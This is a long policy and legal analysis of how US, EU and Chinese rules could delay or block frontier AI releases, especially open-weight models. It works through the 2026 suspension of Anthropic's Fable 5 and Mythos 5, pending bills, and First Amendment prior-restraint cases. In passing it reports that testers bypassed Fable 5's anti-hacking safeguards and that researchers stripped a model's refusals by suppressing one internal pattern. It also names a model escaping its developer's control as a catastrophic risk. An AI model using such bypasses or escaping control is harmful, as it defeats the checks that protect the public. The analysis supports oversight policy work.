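In August 2024 the government testing center now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced that the center would have access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would suggest safety improvements. The arrangement did not let the center delay a release. A company could ignore the suggestions, much as a clinical trial sponsor can ignore an FDA comment issued without a clinical hold.

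The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump issued on June 2, 2026, added a more formal system. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability and an accompanying voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", early users whom the government helps to choose. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

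The order's 30-day review is advisory. An AI developer can decline to take part. If it does take part and the results are bad, the order gives nobody the power to extend the 30 days or stop the release. The order also rules out reading its framework as authority for a mandatory licence covering the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The 30 days resemble the FDA's initial review of a drug trial, except that a sponsor breaks the law by skipping the FDA's review. The order's review covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model for it.

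The order is written for a staged release, first to the government, then to trusted partners and then to everyone else. A developer that publishes its weights to everyone at once has no trusted-partner stage, so it is unclear when its 30 days would end. According to press reports, the framework the agencies produced in August exempts American developers' open-weight models. If so, these models get less review than models a company could withdraw the same day, even though open weights cannot be recalled. The exemption would still appeal to anyone who shares Hedlin's fear that American restrictions would leave the market to Chinese models.

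In September the White House obtained further voluntary commitments from AI companies in its Accord on Super Intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force carrying out the accord has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. According to Reuters, the companies that agreed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model in December, is not among them. An auditor can make a bad result harder for a company to ignore, but because the accord is voluntary, the company still decides what to do about it.

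### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June order limited only what its own framework could authorise. It did not affect the powers agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's newest model. Mythos 5 was the same model without the safeguards against hacking, and Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's guide to the episode, says Anthropic offered it only to selected partners and vetted operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic said it had limited the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. But Amazon and five other companies that tested the release found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which gave them the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.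 The administration blamed Anthropic for the export controls that followed.

In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic objected in a public statement, quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, which left the company to infer what the concern was.

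Anthropic turned off both models for every customer that day to make sure it complied. Americans therefore lost access too, although the order was about foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed to start checking their users' nationality.

Negotiations followed, and on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had produced "significant progress" (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 began to return on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards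 for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The order worked much like a clinical hold, but with less procedure. Anthropic at first had no list of problems to answer. However, the controls lasted only 18 days, less time than the FDA may take just to explain a hold.

The evidence against Fable 5 was fairly specific, since several companies had got past its safeguards, and a short suspension while Anthropic fixed the problem would be easy to defend. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which technical or policy changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model that returned in July was any safer, or whether the government had mainly wanted Anthropic's cooperation on future models.

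Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute required approval. That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after the government asked it to, according to Axios. The request was formally advisory, like the FDA's request that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, which Sarepta at first refused. But OpenAI received its request about two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models offline by letter, and it had good reason to think that refusing might bring a similar letter.

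Some observers think the government now has an informal approval system. ARI's policy blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI is an advocacy group that wants Congress to create a federal system, so it has an interest in making the present one look arbitrary. Still, the June episode fits the description, because a developer trying to avoid Anthropic's experience would not have known which test to pass, how long a review would take or who would hear an appeal.

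### Why export controls largely stop at publication

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. They define exports broadly. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign employee who is not a permanent resident, that can count as an export to the employee's home country. This explains why the June order mentioned foreigners inside the United States. The department can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first writing a general rule. Digital Applied describes the June order as a restriction of this kind. The order was technically a ban on exporting without a licence, but it had the effect of a suspension because the department soon dropped the licence requirement.

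One could argue that Anthropic was not exporting the model at all, because a customer of a hosted model gets answers to questions while the weights stay on the company's servers. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so that argument was left unsettled.

Published weights are also hard to control, because the regulations generally do not apply to technology or software once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for instance by posting it on an open website. It would make little sense to require a licence to send a foreigner something he can already download. In January 2025 the department issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models and, following the same logic, left out models whose weights were already public. Four months later, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

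The exemption for published material has exceptions. The department still controls some published encryption software, and in 2020 it kept control over ready-to-use computer files for making firearms, even if someone posts them online. It could perhaps write a similar exception for dangerous model weights, but it would have to defend the rule against a First Amendment challenge.

Such an exception could only work if the developer obeyed it before publishing the weights. If Anthropic had put Fable 5's weights on a public website three days before the same letter arrived, the foreign users the government was worried about could already have had their own copies, which Anthropic could not have switched off. In June the government needed only one company's cooperation, which it got within hours.

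### Five proposals in Congress

Congress is considering several ways to give the government clearer power to stop a release. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let officials block dangerous ones. Rep. Lori Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House.

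Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill, and Sen. Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The table uses the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which had detailed rules for emergency orders.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Licensed private organisations | Commerce Secretary, by temporary order | Release allowed |
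| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | New Commerce regulator | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Apparently allowed if the model meets federal standards |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute | The government, subject to challenge in court | Apparently allowed |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Automatic bar if the developer avoids testing | No release until the developer takes part |

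The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, because a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Formalising the practice may be the bill's main advantage, because a company would at least know that it needed permission and whom to ask. They do not discuss how the bill treats open weights, but a requirement for approval before release would naturally cover publishing a model's weights.

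Hawley's bill would make testing compulsory, but the results would apparently be only advisory, as with an environmental impact statement. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, says that nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations unless its developer took part in an Energy Department testing program. The developer would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including the code, training data and weights. The fine for breaking the rule would be at least $1 million a day. The definition of deployment expressly includes open-source release, so the rule would cover published weights. But the summary mentions no score that a model has to reach. If a model failed every test, its developer would get a report, Congress would hear about the results in a later plan, and the release could apparently go ahead.

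The SAFE AI draft would give the government the most direct role. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of their three drafts, partly because federal evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before even internal use. They could presumably test the weights directly. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

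Jacobs describes the emergency power as a targeted one, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Secretary would get that power almost immediately, but most of the bill would not apply for 18 months. By then, open models may well have overtaken today's best closed models.

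The Senate draft is the hardest to judge because the senators writing it had published no text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a duty of care, under which developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators were still arguing about who would run the tests, and Klobuchar wanted government experts involved. Unlike the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

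### How an emergency order would work

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed picture of how a suspensive power over AI might operate. Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led that version. The November revision keeps the private evaluators and a power to block models, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.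 Each order would have to list the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

This is close to a clinical hold, with more protection for the developer. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington, D.C. The bill would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made a repeat of the June episode much harder, at least if the government cited that kind of risk.

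Under these protections, an order could expire before the Secretary had finished the case for renewing it. The developer could then publish the weights the same day, and a later finding could not undo the release. A provisional order followed by a final one would give officials about four and a half months. That should be enough time for a second test, but the Secretary would need more than a bad test result.

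The July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute materially to the harm in one of several listed ways, such as by helping someone develop a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. An emergency order would also require the risk to be "present or impending". Kimi K3 could probably attack small, weakly defended company networks, but even if criminals carried out thousands of these attacks, a single one would rarely cause $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would also have to argue that a catastrophe was impending before anyone outside the company had the weights. A developer could answer that the test results did not show how likely an attack was.

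The bill deals with open weights more carefully elsewhere. It defines deployment to include making a model available for copying and modification, which fits open-weight releases. Releasing the weights of a model that the developer already offers in another form may also count as a "substantial modification". A company that began with a hosted service and later published the weights would therefore have to publish a new report on the model's capabilities and risks, if the change called for a new risk assessment. But the company could release the report on the same day as the weights, which would leave no time for anyone to object.

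Another clause affects the comparisons with existing models that OpenAI and Thinking Machines used to support their releases. The bill would exclude risk from information already available to the public in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model like the ones under review. A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not another company's chatbot, which would help stop developers from each justifying a release by the one before. However, the part of the definition about weapons refers to assistance that is "not publicly available", and a lawyer might argue that help from a rival's downloadable model is public.

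The coverage limits could matter more than any of these definitions. Only "very large" developers would have to hire a licensed private evaluator. A company would count as very large if it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. That would include the richest American companies, but probably not Moonshot AI or Thinking Machines. If a private evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A smaller developer could publish equally dangerous weights without hiring an evaluator, so the Secretary might learn of the danger only from someone else.

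The emergency power would apply to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation, but the bill would not let them lower it. Raising it would spare ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, which seems to be what the drafters intended. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a threshold that cannot be lowered will miss a growing number of dangerous models.

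The bill would also require a company with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company promised in its framework not to release the weights of models above a certain level of danger, it could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking that promise. But the company could change the framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, so it could remove the promise and release the weights before explaining why.

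CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on having developers write and publish such frameworks, and some states already have laws built around them. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it gives no official the power to stop a release. The effect of a failed evaluation in California therefore depends on the developer's own framework.

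None of the five federal proposals had become law by early December. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate AI bills under discussion in mid-September had no timetable for a vote. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Schiff introduced his only a month before that date, so its supporters will almost certainly have to introduce it again. It may have better prospects then, since Hashim and colleagues expect the Democrats to control Congress from January.

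### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The European Union has already given its regulator a power that Congress is still debating. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must test the model for serious risks and reduce them.

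The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. But the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before imposing these measures, it can open talks with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. A developer that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

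Under the Act's original timetable, these powers began on August 2, 2026. Developers whose models were on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties.

The Act exempts developers of open-weight models from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and other companies, unless the model has systemic risk. The most capable open-weight models are therefore subject to the same powers as closed ones. In practice, a "recall" of published weights could do little more than stop the developer, and perhaps large hosting sites, from offering them in Europe. The power would be much more effective if the Commission used it while the model was still a hosted service, but it may not get the chance, because a developer can publish a new model's weights on the day it launches.

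### China's filing rules

China reviews many AI services before the public can use them. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials treat the filing as a condition for launching, which makes the system largely prohibitive. Much of the review concerns political and other forbidden content, so a model could pass that part and still be good at breaking into computer networks.

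The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. A laboratory that only posted weights for download would therefore seem to fall outside the filing requirement, but a company that used those weights to run a public chatbot in China would have to file. DeepSeek and Moonshot offer chatbots as well as weights, so they have to deal with the regulator anyway, and it could presumably pressure them informally over a planned release. But under the filing rules, a dangerous result in a hacking test is not clearly a reason to keep weights private, and for now DeepSeek's own committee makes that decision.

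## Would US courts let the government delay or forbid the publication of weights?

If Congress let officials stop the release of an open-weight model, the first developer they stopped would probably sue under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". No court seems to have decided whether weights count as speech. If they don't, Congress can license them much as it licenses drugs. Even if they do, officials might be able to delay a release, but probably only briefly and with a judge's approval.

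### The rule against prior restraint

A prior restraint is an official order, made before publication, that forbids someone to publish something. American courts are much less willing to allow prior restraints than punishment after publication. A newspaper that prints a libel may have to pay damages, but a judge will almost never stop it from printing one.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that national security alone is not enough to justify a prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers usually quote a test that two of the justices proposed in that case, which requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

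Drug and reactor licensing avoid this problem because pills and reactors are not speech. The FDA can stop a company from selling an unapproved drug, but the company can still publish the formula and the trial results. Mark and Scher similarly argue that a skyscraper's plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers, but that the First Amendment does not protect the building's working parts, such as the lift shafts and fire exits. Weights are harder to classify because posting them online both distributes a working product and publishes a file.

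### Are weights speech?

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and a paper describing it. Export rules required a licence to publish either, and the State Department refused him one. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts the case that followed, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Two of the three appeals judges compared source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to a mathematician's equations. They held that Bernstein's code was protected speech even though a computer could run it. They also found that the export rules set no firm deadline for a decision and gave him no way to challenge a refusal in court. The full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but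 the government settled first and let him post the code. The ruling is therefore not binding, though other courts often cite it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court agreed that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could therefore accept that a developer's weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on publishing them.

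Rozenshtein thinks weights generally aren't speech at all, because people use them and don't read them. Even an expert can't tell what a model's billions of numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. This makes weights more like object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. (Mark and Scher write that the *Bernstein* judges declined to protect object code, but Rozenshtein is more careful and says they left the question open.) He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to show them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because by that reasoning almost any object would be speech about itself.

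A developer could answer that people use a language model, unlike a padlock, mainly to produce words. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban a video game just because its object code is unreadable, and that a ban on weights might similarly violate the rights of the model's users. But he replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. This is the weaker part of his case, because courts don't ordinarily let the government ban one newspaper because readers can buy another. Some users also need a copy that they can change or that never sends their data to a company.

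The users' claim depends on whether a model's output is protected speech. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face that question said it was "not prepared" to call such output speech, and that the case then settled. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation, says the judge's view defied law and logic. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model has no intentions, so its output isn't speech and users have no free-speech right to receive it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person makes with a model, much as they protect other things people make with tools. That seems likely, since someone who uses a model to write a pamphlet intends to write one. But a court could protect the pamphlet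 and still let the government regulate the software used to produce it.

Scholars are divided. Salib describes an emerging consensus that AI outputs are protected speech, and argues against it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, "quite weak". Its contributors all held this view, though they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

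If weights are at least partly speech, the standard a court applies depends largely on whether the government is restricting particular content. Courts require only an important purpose and a reasonable fit between purpose and rule when a restriction applies regardless of the message, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night. If the rule targets particular content, they require a compelling purpose and very precise drafting. Testing whether a model can break into a network is fairly easy to describe as testing what it does, but testing whether it can explain how to grow a dangerous virus looks more like judging content, as Mark and Scher admit.

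They think a rule of the second kind could still survive, and point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). There the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from training two listed terrorist organisations in law and peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. But the ban covered only help coordinated with the listed organisations, and the group could still speak to everyone else. A developer that posts weights on a public website offers them to everyone, so *Holder* helps the government less than it first appears.

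### The film that tested the censors

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, challenged Maryland's film censorship by showing a French film about the Irish revolution without first sending it to the state's censors. *Freedman v. Maryland*, in Middle Tennessee State University's free-speech encyclopedia, calls the film unobjectionable. Maryland convicted Freedman even though it admitted that it would have licensed the film.

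In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The censors had no deadline. If they rejected a film, the cinema had to sue and persuade a judge that the film was protected, and it could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case that gave dates, the first court ruling took four months and the final ruling took six. Maryland's highest court had reversed the censors in every reported case.

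The Court let the state require films to be submitted in advance, but only with three safeguards. First, the censor must prove that the film is unprotected. Second, the censor must either license the film or go to court within a "specified brief period", and any ban before the court's final decision must last for the shortest fixed time that allows a sound ruling. Third, the court must decide promptly. The justices cited, as an example, a New York procedure against obscene books that required a hearing within a day after both sides had stated their case and a decision within two days after the hearing. In 1968, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days of official review before the censor went to court was too long.

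### Reports, holds and licences under *Freedman*

Advisory review is the legally safest of the three arrangements, because the developer can publish the weights whatever the report finds. The government could probably also require the developer to submit the model beforehand, at least if the review has a deadline. If the developer has to wait for the report and the agency has no deadline, the review becomes a prior restraint.

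Government advice can also amount to a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that only "advised" book distributors that certain titles were unsuitable for young people, because the distributors reasonably feared prosecution if they ignored the advice. OpenAI might have argued similarly that the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 was a threat, since it came about two weeks after officials had forced Anthropic's models offline.

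A time-limited hold is more vulnerable to legal challenge but could probably satisfy *Freedman* if Congress drafted it carefully. The 45-day provisional order in the July version of the FRONTIER Act is slightly shorter than the period the Court rejected in 1968, and the Commerce Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. But the order would take effect without a judge's approval, and the developer would have to sue to challenge it. A final order would then extend the hold by 90 days.

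The justices insisted that the censor go to court partly because a cinema owner might not think one film worth a long lawsuit. A large AI company has much more at stake in a new model and can afford the lawyers, so a judge might worry less about who has to sue. A university group or a small start-up would be closer to Freedman's position. To be safe, Congress could let the Secretary hold the weights for two or three weeks and require the Secretary to ask a court for any longer delay. The justices also suggested that cinemas could submit films early enough to finish any dispute before opening night. Developers could likewise give testers the weights a month or two before the planned release, so that much of the delay would fall before that date.

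An open-ended licence requirement is the most vulnerable of the three to a court challenge. If it were modelled on drug or reactor law, it would fail every part of the *Freedman* test, because the developer would have to prove that the model was safe, the ban would last until the agency acted, and no judge would be involved unless the developer sued. The NRC could refuse Oklo's reactor without finding it dangerous because the company had supplied too little information. Under *Freedman*, an agency that couldn't show a danger by the deadline would have to let the developer publish.

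Mark and Scher nevertheless think courts would accept licensing for AI models if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify any refusal. But they also want developers to demonstrate safety before release, and it is not obvious how that requirement fits with the government's burden. Congress could require developers to hand over their test results and make the agency prove that those results justify a refusal. If the agency also had a short deadline, after which the developer could publish, the licence would work much like a hold.

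The June order against Anthropic would have been hard to defend under these rules. Rozenshtein, who doubts that weights are speech, called it "standardless". The order covered access to a hosted model rather than publication, but a similar order about weights would have the same faults.

These safeguards may not apply if a court decides that weights aren't speech. Mark and Scher add that a licensing scheme does not need them if it is content-neutral and regulates only the time, place or manner of speech.

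### The hydrogen bomb article

An American court has blocked a publication for fear of catastrophe, though only for a few months. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. The government asked Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, to stop it under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons. Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and a longer one later that month, after the magazine turned down his offer of mediation.

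In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the magazine said the information in its article was already public. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons, swore that some of it was not, and Judge Warren agreed. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He wrote that other countries might eventually build one anyway, but that sometimes "time itself may be very important".

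Warren relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but a later court could correct the mistake. Wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which no court could undo. His reasoning is close to Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting before an irreversible decision, and a government lawyer would surely use it in a case about weights.

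The order lasted about six months. In September another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether Warren was right.

The case gives some support to a short hold, because Warren thought it worth delaying the article even though others might work out the same facts. But the government's case collapsed once someone else published those facts in a letter. The order bound only the magazine and the people working for it, so it did not cover the letter's author. If officials held back an American model and a Chinese developer then released equally capable weights, the American developer could return to court and argue that its release would add little danger. The best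 Chinese and American open-weight models are only about three months apart by Raschka's measure, so a long hold might often end this way. A model would still be harder to duplicate than the article, because a rival would have to train one at great expense, while the letter needed only a writer who understood the subject.

The evidence of danger would also be weaker than it was for the hydrogen bomb in 1979, when people already knew what the bomb could do. In 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Since then, AI models have broken into some demanding simulated networks. A judge would still have to decide how likely somebody was to use a particular model for a catastrophic attack, and how soon.

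### Should Congress add the safeguards anyway?

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, Lawfare, October 2026) proposes a way to legislate before the courts decide whether weights are speech. Vagle thinks the answer is unclear, but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections either way. Mark and Scher give similar advice, mainly to avoid losing in court later. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and a way for Congress to override the decision.

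Including safeguards in a licensing law has a fairly clear advantage. If a court struck down a law without them, it might do so just as a developer was about to publish a dangerous model. If weights turned out not to be speech, the safeguards would still give developers a deadline and a hearing, which Anthropic did not have in June.

Somebody who agrees with Rozenshtein about weights could object that Congress would be giving up a useful power for nothing. Congress can make a drug company prove that its product is safe, and if weights are a product too, it could require the same of an AI developer. If the government bore the burden of proof instead, a poorly understood model would be released by default. That default is much less tolerable for weights than it was for films, because the state could still prosecute a film's exhibitor and stop further showings, whereas nobody can recall published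 weights.

The opposite objection is that safeguards make licensing seem acceptable. Two justices in *Freedman*, William Douglas and Hugo Black, would have allowed no film censorship at all, even with a quick review. By their reasoning, a well-designed licence for weights would still be a licence to publish, and officials might later want one for other software.

Judges may also struggle to decide such cases in a few days. Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but concluded that it would only add more opinions. He didn't have to settle every dispute to order a short hold, because a judge who grants a temporary order decides whether the government is likely to win, not whether it has proved its case. In a free-speech case, though, the government starts with a strong presumption against it.

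## Which features of these regimes would transfer to open-weight models?

Congress could adopt individual features of these regimes without copying any of them whole. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a workshop of drug and AI experts, calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and examines the agency's powers one at a time. The institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. Some features of drug, reactor and environmental review would need only small changes to suit open-weight models, while others depend on conditions that published weights don't meet.

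### The deadline

The FDA can let a drug trial begin if it hasn't objected within 30 days because it can still stop the trial later. Nobody can recall published weights, but some proposals would still allow release by default when a review isn't completed. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. If CAISI lacked the time, staff or hardware to complete the evaluation, the developer could release its model without penalty.

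In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this rule is weakest when the evaluator is busiest and suggests a time-limited extension instead. That seems clearly better for open weights, because a single extension of fixed length would give CAISI more time when it is overloaded, and the developer would still know the latest date to which CAISI's failure to respond could delay a release.

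The law also has to define when the review period starts, because FDA and NRC reviewers have both gained time by finding applications incomplete. It could list what the developer must submit, such as the weights and the developer's own test results, and start the period when everything on the list has arrived.

A review can't take long either. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a 30-day wait takes up 7 to 10 percent of a model's life unless testers get the weights before the planned release.

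### Grounds, reasons and answers

The FDA can list its grounds for a hold because its reviewers know how to recognise an unsafe dose or an undescribed impurity. Evaluators can now test a model's hacking ability in a comparable way, but Khan points out that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control (an AI system acting outside its developer's control) or AI's ability to speed up its own development. If Congress listed those dangers as grounds today, officials would have to judge them largely by impression.

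Anthropic (2026) has proposed a short list of grounds on which an agency could act. The agency could do so if a developer had not completed the required reports and evaluations, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. In one version of the proposal, the agency could not rely on its own view of the risk.

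The wording about catastrophe would have to change for open-weight models. Anthropic would judge models "as deployed", taking their active safeguards into account. That suits a hosted model, but an evaluator of a downloadable one should count only safeguards that survive a serious attempt to remove them.

Written reasons transfer easily. An evaluator that has just run a test can describe it, so it could include the explanation with its order, whereas the FDA's explanation can come up to 30 days later. There is some demand for this in Congress, where five Democratic senators pressed the administration in August about its standards for judging a model's national security risk (Sen. Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An explanation of exactly how a model broke into a network could help attackers, so the public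 version would have to omit some details.

The complete response is harder to transfer. A trial sponsor can often solve the problem itself, for instance by spacing out the doses. An AI developer has fewer lasting fixes, because users can remove any refusals it adds. It could retrain the model without the dangerous material, publish a weaker version, or wait. Thinking Machines observes that a model held back today can become less risky as the defences around it improve. A hold might therefore end because a software company repaired a flaw that the model could exploit. The order should name any such condition, or the developer could do everything in its power and still not know when it may publish.

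### Keeping the weights back while the service runs

A partial clinical hold can stop new patients from joining a trial while current ones keep taking the drug. Similarly, a regulator could let a developer offer an open-weight model as a monitored service but delay the release of its weights. This may be the most useful feature to borrow, because a developer can easily offer the service without releasing the weights, and many users need only the service.

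Thinking Machines describes such a path. A small group would use the model first, through the company's servers, and the general public would follow. The company could also offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data but the weights never leave the company's servers. Customers could do more harm this way than with an ordinary service, but the company could still monitor them and cut them off. Vetted safety researchers could be given the weights to study, since some weaknesses are visible only from inside the model. For example, researchers with open weights discovered that they could remove a model's refusals by suppressing a single pattern in its internal activity.

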